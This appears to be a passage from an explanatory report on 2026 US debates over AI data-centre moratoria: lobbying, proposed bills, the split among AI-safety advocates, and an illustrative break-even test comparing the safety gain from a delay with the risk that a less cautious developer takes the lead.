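Policymakers also respond to these frictions by trying to remove them, as with the tariff exemption for servers and the federal push for faster permits. Fox Business' *New York's AI data center pause sparks warnings* reports warnings that the state's moratorium would help China and drive investment elsewhere.

Lobbying has grown too. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Innovation Council Action, which supports the AI industry, planned to spend over $100 million on Republicans in the 2026 midterm elections. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Mitch Jones of Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that called for a national moratorium in October 2025, took such spending as evidence that the industry was worried. The lobbying could also outlast the frictions. If a local ban delays AI by a few days but prompts companies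 to fund opponents of all AI regulation, the ban could do more harm than good for safety.

Some politicians want to deal with the complaints without slowing AI. A bill from Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal would make data centres supply their own power, so that households don't pay for it. Newsweek also describes a bill from the Republican senator Jon Husted to make technology companies pay for the generation and infrastructure they need. The Senate blocked it, but President Trump had said he would sign it. Higher electricity bills cause much of the opposition, so laws like these might weaken support for moratoria while the largest companies pay more and keep building.

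The politics moved the other way after the November 2026 midterms, when Republicans lost heavily. Hawley urged his party to pass a moratorium before it lost its Senate majority. The Republican Roger Marshall supports local bans, and the Democrat Raphael Warnock wants a statewide one in Georgia. Their reasons are mostly local, such as electricity bills and pollution. Matt Hasan, an economist quoted by Newsweek, warned that demanding accountability from developers is different from being ready to stop construction nationwide.

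### Where do safety advocates stand on moratoria?

People who worry about catastrophic risks from AI are divided over moratoria. Sanders is the most prominent supporter, and he has discussed the dangers with well-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. The House version of his bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), was introduced in June and would stop construction until Congress protects the public "from the dangers of artificial intelligence". By September he had gone further and proposed banning superintelligent AI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

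Supporters also argue that only a national ban could work. AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* says developers respond to local bans by moving to places with weaker protections. The institute is mainly concerned about effects on the public, such as higher utility bills, but the same point applies to slowing AI.

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, reject a ban on new American data centres. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, they argue that a ban wouldn't directly address the danger and that companies could still build dangerous AI. They want governments to prohibit superintelligence instead.

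Nat Purser, of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, shares many of Sanders's worries but also opposes the bill. In Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, she calls it an indirect attempt to pause AI by regulating buildings to limit compute. She expects construction to move to countries with weaker rules, where the United States would have less influence. She asks supporters, "what do you plan to do with the time you've bought?" Her own proposals include compulsory testing of frontier models by an AI safety institute, protection for whistleblowers and stricter export controls on chips.

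The bill does include export controls, which would restrict sales of computing equipment to countries without comparable AI rules. Purser objects that this would impose American labour and environmental priorities on other countries. A commenter on Asterisk replied that, with those controls, the bill is the closest thing to a pause that anyone in office is offering. Another thought the bill could unite people worried about jobs or the environment with people worried about catastrophe.

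Andy Masley, a writer who worries about advanced AI but has spent much of his time correcting false claims about data centres, thinks the backlash is neutral or somewhat harmful for safety. He argues that restrictions mostly raise the price of AI for the public and barely affect frontier training, because it happens at perhaps a dozen campuses. He also fears that voters will see a moratorium as the toughest possible stance on AI, so politicians who back one will get the credit without regulating the models.

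Masley cites an estimate by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan that a one-year ban on new data centres in one state delays AI by about 5 to 10 hours, even if nobody builds the blocked data centres elsewhere. That seems right for a state with few data centres, but too low for Texas. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a ban would cause a delay of 5 to 10 hours in a state with 0.1% to 0.2% of the world's new computing capacity. A ban in a state with 1% would delay AI by more than two days.

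If a national ban stopped half of the world's new capacity for a year and none of that capacity moved abroad, compute would grow 1.75-fold that year instead of 2.5-fold, which is a delay of 4.7 months. Masley accepts that a national moratorium might be good policy if strict export controls also limited China's ability to catch up. So he disagrees with the bill's supporters partly about how likely it is to pass with controls strong enough to work.

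In April, Shakeel Hashim wrote in Transformer that the bill was poorly thought out and had virtually no chance of passing. He considers safety advocates a "very junior partner" in the movement against AI, and quotes the policy writer Anton Leicht, who expects environmental and labour groups to get their way when priorities conflict. But Hashim doubts that strict rules could pass without popular anger, so he thinks the movement might still be the best chance of getting them. Faiz Shakir, an adviser to Sanders, in turn distrusts traditional safety groups and has accused them of "coziness" with AI development.

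### A break-even test

The arguments about time and leadership can be compared with a simple test. A delay reduces risk overall if

risk reduction per month × months of delay > chance that leadership shifts × added risk if it does

Tariffs, equipment shortages and permitting delays could reduce safety by putting a less cautious developer in the lead. Suppose each month of delay reduces the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and a less cautious leader would raise it by 10 points. A two-month delay then reduces the risk by 0.2 points, but a 2% chance that it changes the leader in this way cancels the gain. These values are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

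| Case | Gain from the delay | Chance of a shift that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points a month, two months, 10 points of added risk | 0.2 points | 2% |
| The same, but a delay of two to four weeks | 0.05 to 0.1 points | 0.5% to 1% |
| The same, but a delay of twelve months | 1.2 points | 12% |
| Two months, but only 0.02 points a month | 0.04 points | 0.4% |
| Two months, but 0.5 points a month | 1 point | 10% |
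| Two months, but only 2 points of added risk | 0.2 points | 10% |
| Two months, and the new leader is more cautious | 0.2 points | No chance is high enough |

A longer delay can be worth having despite a higher chance that the lead shifts to China, but it also makes that shift more likely. After a two-month delay, the United States would still lead by at least four months, so the chance of China taking the lead would be small, though it could easily exceed 2%. After a twelve-month compute delay that left China unaffected, either country might be ahead. If the odds were even, the expected harm would be 5 points of risk and the gain only 1.2 points. The delay would be worth having only if the new leader added less than 2.4 points of risk.

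A shift between American companies is more likely than a shift to China, but it might add less risk, or even reduce risk overall. If shortages mainly help companies that are more careful than the ones they displace, as may have happened in 2026, the right-hand side of the test becomes negative and any delay helps.

The value of 0.1 points a month, or 6 points over five years, is generous for someone who thinks the overall danger is small. Grace cites a survey in which the typical machine learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5% to 10%. If that estimate is right, five years of safety work at this rate would remove most of the risk, compared with about an eighth if the chance is 50%.

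People who think the danger is very high often also think it matters less who leads. Grace argues that it is futile for a more safety-minded team to win if it doesn't know how to make its AI safe. Someone with that view would estimate a large gain from each month of delay and a small added risk, and both favour delay. This helps explain why Ruthenis welcomes frictions that other safety advocates regard as dangerous. Someone who expects careful companies to succeed where careless ones would fail would estimate a small gain and a large added risk, and could reject even a short delay.

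The test leaves out the benefit rivals can get from each other's safety research. In Grace's model, two developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one example, the rival does no safety work but gets half the benefit of the other developer's. The more careful developer does best to put everything into safety, even though that cuts its chance of finishing first from 50% to zero, because a safer rival is worth more to it than a chance of winning unsafely. But that developer moves its effort from capabilities to safety, whereas a tariff or a late transformer takes resources away without putting any into safety. A developer slowed this way could lose its lead without making its rival any safer.
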